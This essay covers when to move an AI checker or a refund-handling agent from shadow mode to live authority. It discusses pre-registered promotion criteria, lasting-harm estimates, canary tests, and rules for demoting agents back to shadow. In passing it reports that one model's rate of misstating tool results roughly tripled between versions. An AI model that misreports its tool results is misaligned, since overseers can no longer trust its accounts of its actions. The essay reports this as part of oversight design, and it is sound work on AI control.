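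During shadow deployment, the checker's verdicts appeared only in a separate part of a daily report. A verdict in live use lowers a quality score and alerts a person. The checker never edits what it reads in either mode.

The developer registered three conditions for leaving shadow before reading the shadow data:

- No systematic kind of false alarm remained unfixed.
- The checker had made at least one confirmed catch, or had gone through the period without raising alarms.
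- It cost almost nothing to run on days without alarms.

Writing the conditions down first was meant to control the developer's bias. Someone who has built a tool wants to see it used, but fear of false alarms can also lead them to delay indefinitely. The checker met all three conditions and went live on 25 July 2026.

Accepting a period without alarms as grounds for promotion was better in this case than waiting for a confirmed catch, though it may look lax. The checker raised no alarms in the 12 live days of the study or in the 56 further daily records up to 5 October. If the developer had insisted on a confirmed catch, the checker would still have been in shadow ten weeks later.

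The developer's main defence is that one change of setting would return the checker to shadow. This isn't enough by itself, because the refund company could also restore its old model with one setting. What matters is the harm that occurs before anyone uses the setting and that remains afterwards. Roughly,

lasting harm = n × p × t × d

where n is the number of decisions a day, p is the share that are wrong, t is the number of days before someone notices and switches back, and d is the damage from each wrong decision that switching back doesn't repair.

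At a million requests a year, the refund company handles about 2,740 a day. Suppose the candidate wrongly refuses 2 percent of the requests it handles and nobody notices for three days. If the company had switched every request to the candidate, about 164 customers would be wrongly refused. In a trial with 200 requests a day, 12 would be. The trial is worth running because it spares about 150 customers a wrongful refusal.

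The checker runs once a day. From its 26 clean days in shadow, the upper bound on the share of days with a false alarm was 11 percent, or about three a month. If a person spends ten minutes on each, they lose half an hour a month, so a smaller trial first would have saved almost nothing. Missed faults do little extra harm as long as people keep checking the content themselves, which they did every week. That would change if they came to rely on the checker, because in the offline test it missed all four faults of kinds it had no rule for.

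A prior trial is therefore unnecessary when even a bad result in the first live days would do little lasting harm. Easy reversal helps by shortening t, but only if somebody is watching.

The first live period can then serve as the trial, if the company treats it as one. The checker's first live period came close to this. The checker could only send alerts, its developer planned a 14-day window, and there were rules for judging each alarm. But the three conditions covered when the checker could leave shadow, not when it should return. It is also unclear when the rules for judging alarms were set. The paper's summary puts them before the live window opened, while a later section dates them to 31 July, five days after the first live day. There were no alarms to judge, so this made no difference, but a company should decide on such rules before it turns the setting on.

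The checker raised no alarms during the live period, so that period couldn't show whether its alarms were correct. The registered rules prevented the developer from claiming perfect precision, and the paper reports precision as undefined. A trial is evidence about an action only if the model takes that action during the trial. If a tool rarely acts, the company can plant a known fault in the live system, warn the person on duty, and see whether the alert arrives.

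Such a test would have been useful here. While preparing the switch, the developer found that the program never loaded the file containing the setting, so changing it to "on" would have left the checker in shadow mode without warning. After that repair, an audit on the first live day found that the checker didn't affect the scores, although it was listed in reports as doing so. The shadow run couldn't reveal either fault, because the checker was supposed to have no effect in shadow.

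### One kind of action, one version

If the refund company promotes the candidate, it should write down exactly what it has approved, for example "version 3 may approve or refuse refunds up to $20". A record of good refunds is little evidence about replacements, which depend on stock and delivery. A record from version 3 is also only partial evidence about version 4. For instance, the rate at which OpenAI's model misstated tool results roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

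The model's name isn't enough to identify what the company tested. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an old grant of authority out of date. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or memory | The supplier replaces the language model | Test again before continuing |
| Tools | The agent gains a tool for ordering replacements | Decide on that authority separately |
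| Delegation | The agent passes address checks to a second agent | Give the second agent authority for that task only |
| Stage of the work | The agent moves from drafting a refund to sending it | Require separate permission to send |
| Sources it trusts | Customers' emails enter its permanent memory | Track where each entry came from |
| Safeguards | Someone removes the $20 check from the payment software | Stop the agent |

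A company can easily miss when the work moves to a new stage, because the agent and its tools stay the same. It may have tested the agent only on writing drafts, where a clerk could fix mistakes, while the agent's next step is to send money.

A full trial for every change would be impractical. Zhang and Zhang note that cancelling authority after any change would reject many harmless changes. The company can instead list in advance which changes leave the approval in force. It might accept a spelling correction in the agent's instructions after a short replay, but require a new shadow run and trial for a new language model.

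### Returning a model to shadow

Promotion should be reversible even if the model hasn't changed. The survey recommends tracking how often people override a system, how often they undo its actions, and how often it meets cases it wasn't approved to handle. If unsupported actions increase, or the data the system relies on changes, the system should return to shadow mode until replay and canary results are good again.

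Weber and Taneja require a person's permission for an agent to gain authority, but they let the software remove authority automatically when the correction rate passes a limit or the inputs become too unfamiliar. This difference makes sense when a delay in removing authority does more harm than a delay in restoring it. It would be the wrong rule for a model that nobody can safely replace at short notice.

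The limit for demotion should be looser than the one for promotion, or chance will move a good agent back and forth between having authority and losing it. Suppose an agent's true correction rate is 2 percent and clerks review batches of 100. If more than 3 corrections in a batch cause a demotion, the agent will lose its authority by chance after about 14 percent of batches. If the limit is 6, this will happen after less than half a percent of batches. Serious events need a separate rule that doesn't wait for a full batch. One payment above the cap should stop the refund agent immediately, because it shows that a safeguard has failed.

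Returning a model to shadow also requires another way to make the decisions. The survey notes that people lose practice when a system does their work for them. If the refund company switches off its old system and moves its clerks to other jobs, it may have to leave a faulty model in charge while it rebuilds the alternative. It could avoid this by letting the old system and the clerks keep deciding a small random share of requests. The company could also use those requests to check whether the new model was still doing better than the old system.
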